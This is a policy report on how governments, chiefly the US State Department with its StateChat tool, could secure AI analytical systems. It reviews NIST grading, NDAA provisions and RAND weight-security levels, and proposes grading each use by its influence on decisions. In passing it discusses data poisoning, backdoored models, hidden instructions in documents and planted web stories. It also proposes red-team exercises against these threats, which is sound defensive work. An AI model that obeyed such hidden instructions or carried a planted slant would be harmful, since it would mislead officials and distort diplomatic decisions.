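| Nuclear early warning | A false alarm or a missed attack | Yes, sometimes only when the missiles should have arrived | The state | Major upgrades take years | The display disagrees with the sensors |
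| Diplomatic ciphers | Someone else reads the messages | Users can check that a message decrypts, but not that nobody else can read it | The state or specialised firms | Keys often, machines rarely | Often only through a leak or an arrest |
| Satellite navigation | Jamming and false signals | Yes, against a landmark or another instrument | A few states own the satellites, and private firms make most receivers | Satellites over many years, receivers more often | The signal disappears or contradicts the map |
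| Official statistics | Political pressure and early leaks | Partly, against data that outsiders collect | The state | Figures on a schedule, methods occasionally | Outside estimates differ, or revisions are unusually large |
| Analytical systems | Theft of secrets, slanted answers and loss of access | Only in part, such as figures and quotations | Mostly private firms with many other customers | Models within months or even days, documents daily | Often only if an official notices |

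The lack of a single right answer is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A technician can test a GPS receiver at a point whose position is known, but a brief on a fishing dispute has no correct version to check it against, because two experienced officers would choose different facts and order them differently.

Voting among models may not find the right answer even when one exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A minister could not reliably pick a correct model for each question without already knowing the answer.

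The pace of change makes testing harder still. The US military conceived NORAD's computer system in 1968 and brought it on line in 1979. Hart and Goldwater complained that such equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. Despite the slow pace, the system was not reliable. GAO testified in 1985 that false events were continuing and that the software's design made it hard to change. StateChat, by contrast, changed models within days. A ministry could avoid both extremes by running the new model beside the old one for a few weeks before switching, if its supplier still offers both.

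Analytical systems also have to read material from people who want to deceive their owner. A cipher machine can reject a message that lacks the right key, and a warning satellite measures heat rather than reading text. Navigation receivers face the most similar risk, because they rely on signals that an adversary can imitate. But a receiver accepts only a few kinds of data in a fixed format, whereas a foreign ministry's system must accept almost any text, including the other side's proposals in a negotiation.

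Finally, private companies build most of these models for general use. General-purpose equipment may fit a specialized task badly, as NORAD discovered when the US military made it use standard computers. GAO found that getting those computers' software to work took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources. A foreign ministry has even less influence over a company with millions of other customers.

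A supplier's other customers also offer a ministry some protection. They may discover a fault before the ministry does, and a supplier that gives everyone the same model can't slant it for one ministry without risking discovery by the others. Crypto AG, by contrast, could sell a weak encryption machine to one government and a strong one to another. A ministry that rents its model over the internet usually can't check that it gets the same version as everyone else, so it has to trust the supplier.

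## Which security rules already apply, and what do they miss?

US civilian agencies protect AI analytical systems mainly under rules written for ordinary computer systems. These rules help keep documents secret, but few address the risk of someone deliberately slanting a system's answers. Newer rules directly address attacks on AI, but the most demanding ones apply to the Pentagon and not the State Department.

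### Low, moderate and high impact

An agency has to grade each of its systems by how much harm a security failure could do. The grades come from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. The grade is low if the agency could still do its main work, but noticeably less well. It is moderate if the harm would be serious, such as a significant financial loss or injuries that do not threaten life. It is high if the agency could no longer perform one of its primary functions, or if people could die.

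Officials grade each kind of information in the system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system's grade in each of these three categories is the highest grade given to any information it holds. The highest of the three is the system's overall level, which determines how strict its security controls must be.

Public accounts of StateChat give its overall level, High, but not the grades behind it. The grades below are guesses to illustrate the method.

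| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables that name people at risk | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Papers on fisheries talks | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Officials' questions and the answers | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Routine administration | Low | Low | Low |
| The whole system | High | Moderate | Moderate |

A cable might name a prison doctor who told an American diplomat about torture. If the doctor's government read it, he could be killed, so cables get a high confidentiality grade. Every other grade in the table is moderate or lower, but cables alone make the whole system High. The real grading may have followed similar reasoning, since the U.S. State Department says StateChat could not have used cables at a lower level.

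The method grades the information in a system but not the programs that process it. NIST acknowledges that these programs also need protection, but leaves them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the worst-case grade for the information will cover them. That assumption is reasonable for a filing system, but it can fail for AI. A ministry's chatbot might hold only published catch statistics, which earn low grades, yet a bias planted in the model could distort the government's view of a fishing dispute even if nobody altered the statistics.

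The standard also defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. If a rival plants a false story on a fake local news site and an embassy's system repeats it, the embassy has not suffered a loss of integrity under this definition, because the rival modified nothing that the embassy holds.

Taking the highest grade can also understate what a collection of individually harmless items reveals. The five questions about salmon tariffs described earlier might each deserve a low grade, so the highest grade would also be low, even though the questions together could expose a fallback position. The method also has no set rule for taking the number of users into account. StateChat could have received the same grade with 150 testers as with 62,000 users if it held the same kinds of document.

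Managers can correct for some of this. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds nothing that needs more than a low grade for confidentiality. The managers raise the grade to moderate anyway, because an outsider could learn how the system works. A ministry could raise the integrity grade of its chatbot for a similar reason. StateChat's overall level is already the maximum, so a higher integrity grade would not change it, and the department would have to add checks on the model itself.

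### High Value Assets

The US government has a separate programme for its most important systems, which it calls High Value Assets. *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (Mulvaney, 2018), a memo from the White House budget director, gives three grounds for including a system. A system qualifies if it holds information "of high value to the Government or its adversaries", if the agency cannot carry out its primary essential functions on time without it, or if it is critical to the security of the civilian government as a whole.

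StateChat probably qualifies as a High Value Asset for the information it holds, since a foreign intelligence service would value the cables and internal reports it can retrieve. It would be hard to call essential, since the department worked without it until 2024, and the rest of the civilian government does not depend on it for security. Agencies submit their lists of High Value Assets through a restricted government network, so outsiders normally cannot tell whether a particular system is listed.

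The status would bring more scrutiny. Under *BOD 18-02*, a binding directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), agencies review their lists every quarter. DHS and the White House budget office select some of the listed systems for assessment. DHS specialists then examine the system's design and try to break in using the methods of advanced attackers. The agency may not restrict the timing or scope of their work. It has 30 days to fix any major or critical weakness. If it needs longer, it must submit a plan, normally finish within a year and report progress every 30 days.

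Mulvaney also requires agencies' contracts, including those for cloud services, to allow these assessments. If an agency decides not to fix a weakness, its head, in this case the Secretary of State, must sign a letter explaining why. A department is less likely to forget about a weakness if its most senior official has to accept the risk in writing.

These assessments would probably be most useful against theft, because a team that breaks into the document store shows that a foreign intelligence service could do the same. They would be much less likely to find a backdoor planted in the model's training data, because the team would be looking for ways into the network and the backdoor would already be inside the product the department bought.

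### National security systems

These civilian rules do not apply to national security systems. The legal definition of such systems, as given by NIST, covers those that involve intelligence, codes and ciphers for national security, military command or weapons. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, other than routine ones such as payroll, and systems that handle classified information.

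Diplomacy is missing from the list. StateChat excludes classified material, and the fisheries officer's work is not intelligence, so StateChat as publicly described probably does not qualify. A lawyer could argue that it does if analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau use it, because the definition covers any system whose use "involves intelligence activities". But that reading might also cover the department's ordinary email. A version of StateChat for classified cables would qualify much more clearly.

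The civilian rules, including DHS's directives and their 30-day deadline for repairs, would no longer apply to a system with national security status. According to Mulvaney, a system that meets both definitions counts as a national security system and follows rules from a separate committee, sometimes with further guidance from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. One of the two laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also concerns national security systems.

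An unclassified system can hold very valuable secrets. On 17 February 2026, US investigators opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a reportedly unclassified network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI later classed the breach as a major incident.

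Whoever obtained those records might work out whom the FBI was watching. A foreign intelligence service could use that knowledge to warn its agents or to feed the FBI false information through them. Although the network was not an AI analytical system, a log of the questions officials ask such a system is sensitive for much the same reason.

### What auditors found at the State Department

A department also has to carry out the rules. In January 2026, the State Department's chief information officer had 95 open recommendations from GAO, Congress's auditor, according to *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026). Of these, 78 concerned cybersecurity and 17 concerned the management of technology and its staff. GAO withheld the text of 71 because it was too sensitive to publish.

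The total somewhat overstates the problem. The department had dealt with hundreds of recommendations in the previous year and had already sent evidence intended to close 73 of the 95. GAO was still checking that evidence. None of the published recommendations names StateChat.

GAO wanted the department to record events on its systems as fully as the White House requires. Without complete records, investigators might not be able to tell which cables an intruder had read. GAO also asked for a complete inventory of the department's uses of AI, since the existing one lacked required information. An incomplete inventory makes it harder to know which tools need protection.

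The problems are partly organisational. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that State Department bureaus buy much of their own equipment and run many of their own systems, which limits what the chief information officer can secure. Auditors counted 23,689 pieces of hardware and 3,102 installations of operating software that were past the end of their supported life, some of the software by more than 13 years. Even if StateChat itself had excellent security, it could still retrieve a document that an intruder had altered on a neglected system elsewhere.

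By June 2026 the department had produced the list auditors had asked for of its most serious cyber risks across the whole department. But GAO still lacked sufficient evidence that all the department's systems had valid security authorisations, or that staff tested the contingency plans for every High Value Asset each year. The department had submitted evidence on these two recommendations, among others, by January. If StateChat is a High Value Asset, the annual test would be a natural time to find out how an embassy works without it.

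### The defence law for 2026

Congress has written more specific rules for the Pentagon into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on US military policy and spending, which took effect on 18 December 2025.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, the copying of models and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring systems, and for training staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI. These requirements match the attacks an analytical system faces much more closely than the civilian grading method does. But the listed threats do not include false material on the public web, which can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with.

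Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August on how well the Pentagon's existing practices work. The report had to cover approved AI tools, unauthorised AI software, and models from countries the US government considers a security concern.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to set security requirements for companies that develop, host or store its AI, and to add them to its purchasing rules. The requirements must cover dishonest employees, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and apply to model weights and training data as well as finished products. Security must be proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering. Suppliers of the most capable systems would have to give them protection similar to that of a national security system.

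Rules that make suppliers protect the training process could be very useful to customers who can't inspect it. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could help the Pentagon prepare for outsiders and insiders who deliberately corrupt a model. But Congress set no deadline for finishing the supplier requirements and asked only for an update within 180 days. It also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

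Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that speed will take priority. They point to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It is also uncertain how the AI requirements will be enforced. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build them into existing security frameworks such as its certification programme for contractors. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that programme, which it had planned to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

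Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bans the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The defence secretary can allow exceptions for purposes such as research or counterintelligence. The ban reduces the risk that a hostile government will order a supplier to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't address American models trained on Chinese state media from the public web.

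Under section 1533, a new Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must have assessed its major AI systems by January 2028, two years after the law took effect. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. This threshold would include a tool the size of StateChat, but it could exclude one that only a few senior planners use, even if their decisions matter more.

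### What the Pentagon has delivered, and what may change in 2027

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its AI security policy, the June update on supplier requirements or the August report. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June deadline had passed and argued that the content of the requirements matters more than whether the update arrived. The law requires the Pentagon to send the update and the report to congressional committees but does not require it to publish them. Both may therefore exist, but civilian agencies and outside researchers cannot easily learn from them.

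A House subcommittee's May 2026 text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If one office found a hidden instruction in a document, others could then look for the same one. The text would also create a framework for approving and installing new models quickly.

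Another part of the bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. The updated policy would have to cover testing, human involvement and the ability to audit such systems. This is unusual because it would regulate a system for its influence on a decision, whereas the civilian method grades the documents a system holds. It would apply only to military force, and Congress could change or drop it before final passage.

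None of these sections binds the State Department. The Congressional Research Service lists some provisions for the department in the 2026 law. They authorise a trial programme to improve the use of data and AI at diplomatic posts, require internal guidelines for tracking certain commercial cloud services abroad, and require reports to Congress on the department's technology projects. They do not give the department an equivalent of section 1512.

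The State Department could still benefit indirectly. If a company improves the protection of its model weights to satisfy the Pentagon, civilian customers using the same model are better protected too, unless the company keeps a separate version for the military. The law also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, which the State Department could follow voluntarily.

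### Executive action in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Washington Examiner, it aims to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and rejects the idea that security requires licensing AI developers. Using AI to defend a network can help protect the documents StateChat retrieves, but it would not by itself show whether StateChat's own model was sound.

Three days later, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues note that it is unclear how this review will fit with the slower work under section 1533. The Pentagon could spend eight months buying models under the faster process before its standard method for assessing them is due.

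On 29 September several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accept outside auditors.

The accord could cover a part of StateChat that the State Department can't inspect itself. OpenAI developed the last model publicly linked to the chatbot, and an auditor with enough access could check who can alter OpenAI's training data or weights. But Microsoft, whose cloud StateChat was using in 2024, and Palantir, which helped build the chatbot's interface, are not among the six. An audit of OpenAI would also reveal little about the department's own document store or the instructions it gives the model.

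### Britain and the EU

Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, deals with AI more directly than the US civilian grading method does. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Under them, organisations should protect their data and models, check their suppliers, keep records of important prompts, test systems before release and watch for unexpected changes in behaviour. A ministry that followed them would have a better chance of noticing a slanted model than one that only controlled access to its files.

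The code is voluntary, however. The British Foreign Office could make parts of it binding by writing them into its contracts, but it has limited bargaining power when it buys a standard product such as Microsoft Copilot.

The EU's AI Act is binding but may not cover the systems that matter most here. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates it. A tool that only assesses military threats would probably be exempt, but a general chatbot that a foreign ministry uses for both consular letters and crisis reports probably would not, because it also has civilian uses.

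Even if the Act applied, it would not necessarily provide much protection. Its detailed security requirements, which include measures against data poisoning, apply to systems in listed high-risk areas. The list includes assessing visa applications but not drafting diplomatic reports or preparing negotiations. A foreign ministry might therefore have to meet stricter requirements for a visa tool than for one that helps it decide what to concede in a treaty.

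The Act's rules for general-purpose models may help more. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them for serious risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to a model sold on the general EU market, so a ministry could benefit from them even if its own system were exempt.

US systems that are exempt from the civilian rules because they involve national security come under a separate, generally stricter set. The EU's AI Act provides no replacement rules for the systems it exempts and leaves national security to each member state. A French or German system for assessing military threats may be well protected, but that depends on national rules, some of which may be secret.

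## How should an analytical system be governed as a national asset?

A foreign ministry could close many of these gaps without waiting for a new law. It could add AI controls to the rules for ordinary high-impact systems, seek a formal designation for its system, have the state own or host the model, or rely on voluntary standards that officials write with industry. A government can also combine these approaches.

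### Four positions

The U.S. State Department is in effect the main advocate of treating an analytical system as ordinary high-impact IT with added AI controls. No complete method for such a project existed when it began work on StateChat, but its staff found that established practices in security, privacy, record-keeping and purchasing could handle the new problems if the responsible offices worked together. Independent testers checked StateChat for seven qualities, including reliability and explainability, and for ten categories of risk tailored to diplomacy. Slunkin also wants one secure platform for the whole department, connecting data from its embassies, archives and regional bureaus. The best argument for this approach is that a ministry can start at once, with officials who already know their duties. But the existing rules contain little about slanted answers, so each ministry must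 devise its own checks for them.

A government could instead designate the system as critical infrastructure, which would give it priority for help from security agencies, or as a national security system, which would bring separate and stricter rules. No one appears to have published a proposal to do either for a foreign ministry's AI. Banerjee and Aarne come closest, predicting that advanced AI systems will "increasingly resemble critical infrastructure in strategic importance", but they do not recommend designation. The argument for designation is that a ministry can't match a foreign intelligence service alone and needs help from agencies that know how such services work.

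Supporters of state-owned AI worry most about dependence. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to combat aircraft. A country that buys foreign aircraft but can't design and build its own will always rely on a foreign partner, and the same would apply to a ministry that rents a foreign model. Clancy and Naugle also call the costs of independence "enormous". British MPs have made a more modest demand, proposing an amendment that would require the government to publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026).

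Hosting somebody else's model is much cheaper than training one, and it protects the ministry's prompts and its access to the model. But any problems introduced in training remain. Even a state that trains its own model will probably use text from the public web, where a rival can also publish.

Banerjee and Aarne favour voluntary standards. They want NIST to write security guidance for each stage of an AI model's development, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies would exchange warnings. Developers control the training process and understand it best, while the agencies know more about the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone would fund the necessary research. Voluntary standards are easier to revise than laws, but a supplier can ignore them unless its customers write them into contracts.

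The first position seems the best starting point because only the ministry knows which decisions its system influences. The others can help with work a ministry can't do well alone, such as tracking foreign hackers or securing a supplier's training data.

### What designation changed for elections and data centres

On 6 January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the Secretary of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure, including polling places, vote-counting sites, voter registration databases and voting machines. This made state and local election offices a priority for federal cybersecurity help, but only if they asked for it (Johnson, 2017, *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*). The designation also made it easier for federal officials to discuss sensitive weaknesses with them.

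The designation did not allow the federal government to regulate or take over elections, but many state and local officials still opposed it. NASS (2017), the association of the states' chief election officials, called it "legally and historically unprecedented". The designation also did not guarantee that federal help would last. In early 2025 the federal government stopped funding a centre that had passed warnings about cyberattacks to election offices since 2018.

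Designating StateChat in the same way might change little. Johnson added election systems to an existing critical infrastructure sector, government facilities, which may already include the State Department's systems. The department also has no state governments to reassure and already has access to federal security agencies. Designation would matter more if it also covered the companies that host and supply the model.

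On 12 September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, and the designation extends to suppliers, including cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* describes the benefits: a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services after an incident.

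The designation imposed no security standards. The UK government's *Data centres* acknowledges that in March 2026, almost eighteen months later, Britain still had no minimum requirements for the cybersecurity or resilience of data centres. Ten companies earned 80 percent of the industry's revenue, so a failure at one could affect many customers. In July 2022, two data centres serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave, disabling most clinical IT systems at three hospitals.

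Binding duties required a separate law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require operators to manage their risks and report serious incidents, including some near misses, to the regulator Ofcom, which could inspect and fine them. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) still listed the changes as proposals on 23 November 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments the next day, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

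Singapore's rules for data centres imposed duties from the start. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

Even a binding law can miss an important analytical system if it measures the wrong thing. The British bill covers a data centre that an organisation runs only for itself if its computers are rated to use at least 10 megawatts. A server with eight AI chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so a ministry would need about 1,000 of them to reach the threshold:

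10,000 kilowatts / 10 kilowatts = 1,000 servers

The bill's threshold for data centres is based on electricity use, which is a sensible way to judge how many customers an outage would affect but doesn't measure the importance of the decisions a system informs. A ministry could serve all its staff with a data centre far below the threshold. The bill also exempts data centres that handle secret or top secret data for the government, so other rules would have to protect the most sensitive systems.

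### RAND's five security levels and their successors

A scheme for analytical systems must also specify how well the model itself should be protected. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the most widely used starting point. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each level should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

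| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs and sign-in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights stored only on servers, and reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security |
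| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND's list for SL4 includes the US government's High standard for cloud services, but that standard is only one of dozens of measures. A High authorisation like StateChat's is therefore not evidence that a model's weights are safe from a determined state.

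The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes (10⁴ bytes) per second, a thief would need more than three years to extract it:

10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

That speed still allows about 1,700 words of English per second, enough to answer dozens of officers at once. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to normal work.

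The same limit would barely protect the ministry's documents, because a 1,000-word cable takes up about 6 kilobytes and could be sent out in less than a second. RAND deliberately considered only the theft of weights, leaving out tampering, loss of access and the secrecy of other data. It also saw no value in guarding individual copies of a model once the developer had published the weights. A ministry using such a model can skip most protection against copying, but it still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

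The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the researchers who developed the levels have since written an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposing a national "sprint" towards SL5.

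A non-profit task force is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In March it published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND, the task force aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and outside data would stay in a separate area until software and human reviewers had checked it.

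The draft would be especially useful to governments because it builds on NIST's existing catalogue of security controls and addresses planted data. An agency that already applies the NIST controls could see what it would have to add. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, however, that no available method reliably detects data planted by a skilled attacker. They also wrote the draft mainly for AI companies whose models are close to automating AI research, and few ministries need to isolate an entire network to protect a model that thousands of other customers can rent.

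*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second successor, may suit diplomatic secrets better. It defines five levels for protecting the know-how behind AI models. Unlike a huge file of weights, an insight of this kind may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A fallback position in a negotiation is similar, since one sentence can give it away. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it. A ministry could give each negotiation its own document store, but officers would then lose some of the benefit of searching everything at once.

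Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh the value of an insight against the cost of protecting it. None of these three frameworks grades a system by its influence on decisions.

### Grading by influence

A ministry could give each use of its analytical system a secrecy grade, based on the harm if a rival read the data, and an influence grade, based on the harm if a rival could choose the system's answer. The House's draft of the 2027 US defence law applies a similar idea to AI that influences the use of force, but a ministry could apply the grades to any decision.

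The influence grade would depend mainly on how directly the answer leads to a decision, whether anyone can check it in time, and how hard the decision would be to reverse. The grade could be low if staff normally check the answer and can correct a mistake later. It could be moderate if the answer affects what senior officials read or discuss. It would be high if the answer feeds directly into a decision that is urgent or hard to undo. The ministry could raise the grade by one step if many offices relied on the same answers.

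The ministry should keep the grades for secrecy and influence separate instead of using only the higher one. Encryption and strict access rules protect secrets, but they do not correct a slanted summary. A tool graded low for secrecy and high for influence needs good sources, repeated testing and readers with time to check its output, but it may not need an isolated network.

Grading a system by its influence is harder than grading documents, because its answers carry no marking to show how much they influenced a decision. The office that wants a new tool also has a reason to rate its influence low, to avoid extra work. A separate team could choose twenty recent decisions, ask the officials involved what they had read, and trace that material back to the system where possible. The team should repeat this when the tool's use changes, for example if a tool that began by summarising letters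 starts drafting the replies, or later sending them.

### The working parts of a scheme

**One named person has to be responsible for the system.** StateChat has a "product owner" who decides which features come first, wins support from senior officials and sets the standards that testers apply. This gives the tool an advocate, but it also lets the person promoting the tool decide what counts as passing its tests. A ministry should therefore have a second official, outside that team, who can stop a release.

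The ministry should keep an inventory of every use of AI, listing the model version, supplier, document store, users and both grades. Staff have built many other tools on the same platform as StateChat, and each should have its own entry, because one might format travel requests while another supports crisis decisions.

The inventory should also record who holds the model's weights and who can change them. If the ministry hosts the model, it can limit access to a few people and check the file against the developer's published hash. If it rents the model, the contract should state the security level the supplier must meet and let an outsider confirm that the supplier meets it.

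**Approval of model changes.** Two people should approve any change to the model, its instructions or its sources. If the use has high influence, a side-by-side trial should come first. The ministry also needs an emergency procedure that lets staff install a fix immediately and run the full tests afterwards, because a supplier may have to correct a dangerous flaw within hours.

**Fixed test questions.** The State Department already runs regression tests, which check that a new version has not broken something that used to work. A ministry could test for slant in a similar way by putting the same 200 questions about past disputes to both versions. Suppose 180 answers recommend the same thing and 20 change, 16 of them towards making concessions. If innocent changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 16 out of 20 going that way would be:

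(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

The ministry should then delay the release and look for the cause. The result would not prove tampering, because a new training method could also make a model more conciliatory. Testers should keep some of the questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass.

Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test AI developers' infrastructure and private security companies to try to poison the developers' models. A ministry could run a smaller exercise on a copy of its own system. Outside attackers might put a false cable in the copied document store and see whether it reaches a brief, whether the reader believes it, and how long it takes someone to object. This would provide measurements to replace some of the guesses about how often an altered answer changes a decision.

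**Counterintelligence.** Security staff can close a hole in a system, but counterintelligence officers are better placed to work out who made it and why. They might know that a rival has recently tried to recruit one of the supplier's engineers. They may want to leave a planted story in place for a while to learn more about the attacker, whereas the system's owner will want to remove it at once. The ministry should decide in advance who settles that dispute. While the story remains, the ministry should at least keep it away from people making decisions.

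**Incident reporting.** Staff should report near misses as well as successful attacks, as the British bill would require of data centres. If a visitor gives an embassy a document containing a hidden instruction and the model does not follow it, no harm has occurred, but another embassy may later receive the same document. The sharing centre that Banerjee and Aarne propose could pass on the warning without naming the ministry that reported it.

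The ministry should choose a backup for each important use of the system and practise with it, because staff may otherwise discover the backup's gaps during a crisis.

### Four uses, graded

A ministry might use one platform to translate letters, summarise the press, prepare for negotiations and warn of crises. It might grade these uses as follows.

| Use | Secrecy | Influence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
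| Routine translation | Moderate | Low | A bilingual colleague can check a doubtful passage |
| Press summary | Low | Moderate | It affects which events a minister hears about |
| Negotiation brief | High | High | It contains the fallback position and may change it |
| Crisis warning | Moderate | High | Officials may have to act before they can check it |

The grades would lead to different controls.

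| Control | Routine translation | Press summary | Negotiation brief | Crisis warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A cloud approved for sensitive material | Any approved supplier | The ministry's own machines, without web searches | An approved host with a second site |
| Checking answers | Spot checks | A link to every source | The officer reads the key cables herself | Comparison with a separate source of data |
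| Model changes | Ordinary approval | Approval after a test with false stories | Two approvals and a side-by-side trial | The same, with no optional changes during a crisis |
| Test questions | Passages that experts have translated | Past days' news, including known hoaxes | Past disputes | Past crises and quiet periods |
| Attack exercise | A hidden instruction in a letter | A fake local news site | Theft of prompts and a false cable | False data and a sudden outage |
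| Fallback | Translators on call | Staff read the main outlets | A desk officer who knows the history | Duty officers with the original reports |

Treaty translation needs a higher grade. A model that turned "shall" into "should" could change an obligation into a suggestion, and Slunkin notes that even small changes in wording can cause a political backlash at a summit. Two human translators should agree on the final version of a treaty. He also expects rarer languages to need closer supervision for longer, since models translate them less well and the ministry may have only one person who can check.

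A separate influence grade is most useful for the press summary, because its sources are public but a rival can write some of them. The ministry can spend less on secrecy for this summary and more on checking its sources. It should also keep the press tool separate from the tool for negotiation briefs, so that an instruction hidden on a website can't affect the tool that holds the ministry's fallback position.

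A negotiation brief needs strong protection of both kinds. The fisheries officer should be able to see which cables the model used and which relevant ones it left out. Slunkin suggests training negotiation models first on declassified archives and completed talks. That would reduce the harm if someone extracted the training examples, but the model would still need current, secret papers to write a useful brief.

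A small change to a crisis warning system's scores may be enough to mislead officials. German officials acted on the ten highest scores from their PREVIEW tool, so an attacker could have hidden the country in tenth place by lowering its score just enough to make it eleventh. Showing officials the countries just below the cut-off, and any that had recently dropped out of the top ten, would make this harder. An attacker could also produce false alarms until officials stopped paying attention, so the ministry should investigate false alarms as carefully as missed warnings.

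### Objections

Greater secrecy could make it harder for legislatures and courts to hold a government to account. If a ministry classified its test results, nobody outside could tell whether its system was biased or had contributed to a bad decision. The ministry could reduce this problem by publishing the owner's name, the model, the number of users and whether each annual test took place. A legislative committee with security clearance could see the rest. GAO already publishes how many cybersecurity recommendations the State Department has left open, though it withholds most of their text. Open court proceedings can also help, as in the dispute over Claude, where the government conceded that the model was no riskier than others that are hard to inspect. But these measures depend on the government's willingness to give overseers the records, and designating the system a national security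 system would give it more reasons to refuse.

A slow approval process may drive officials to public chatbots, which some American diplomats reportedly use already. StateChat's High authorisation took about a year, but after the first tests the department gave it a conditional authorisation that allowed a larger trial. A ministry could use its grades in a similar way, approving a tool for public documents within weeks and taking longer over one for negotiations. Officials working on negotiations might still be tempted to use public chatbots, so the ministry should offer them an approved tool with fewer features in the meantime.

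Designation might also entrench one supplier. Once a company had met expensive security requirements, a ministry would hesitate to pay for approving another, and smaller companies might never try. The largest companies also have the staff to help write the standards. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, though this does not mean they endorse it. To limit the risk of entrenchment, a government could designate the ministry's system rather than the supplier's product, and require that a second model can replace the first. NIST could also publish the tests so that any company can prepare for them. SL4 and SL5 would still be expensive to meet, so a ministry that requires them will probably have few suppliers to choose from.

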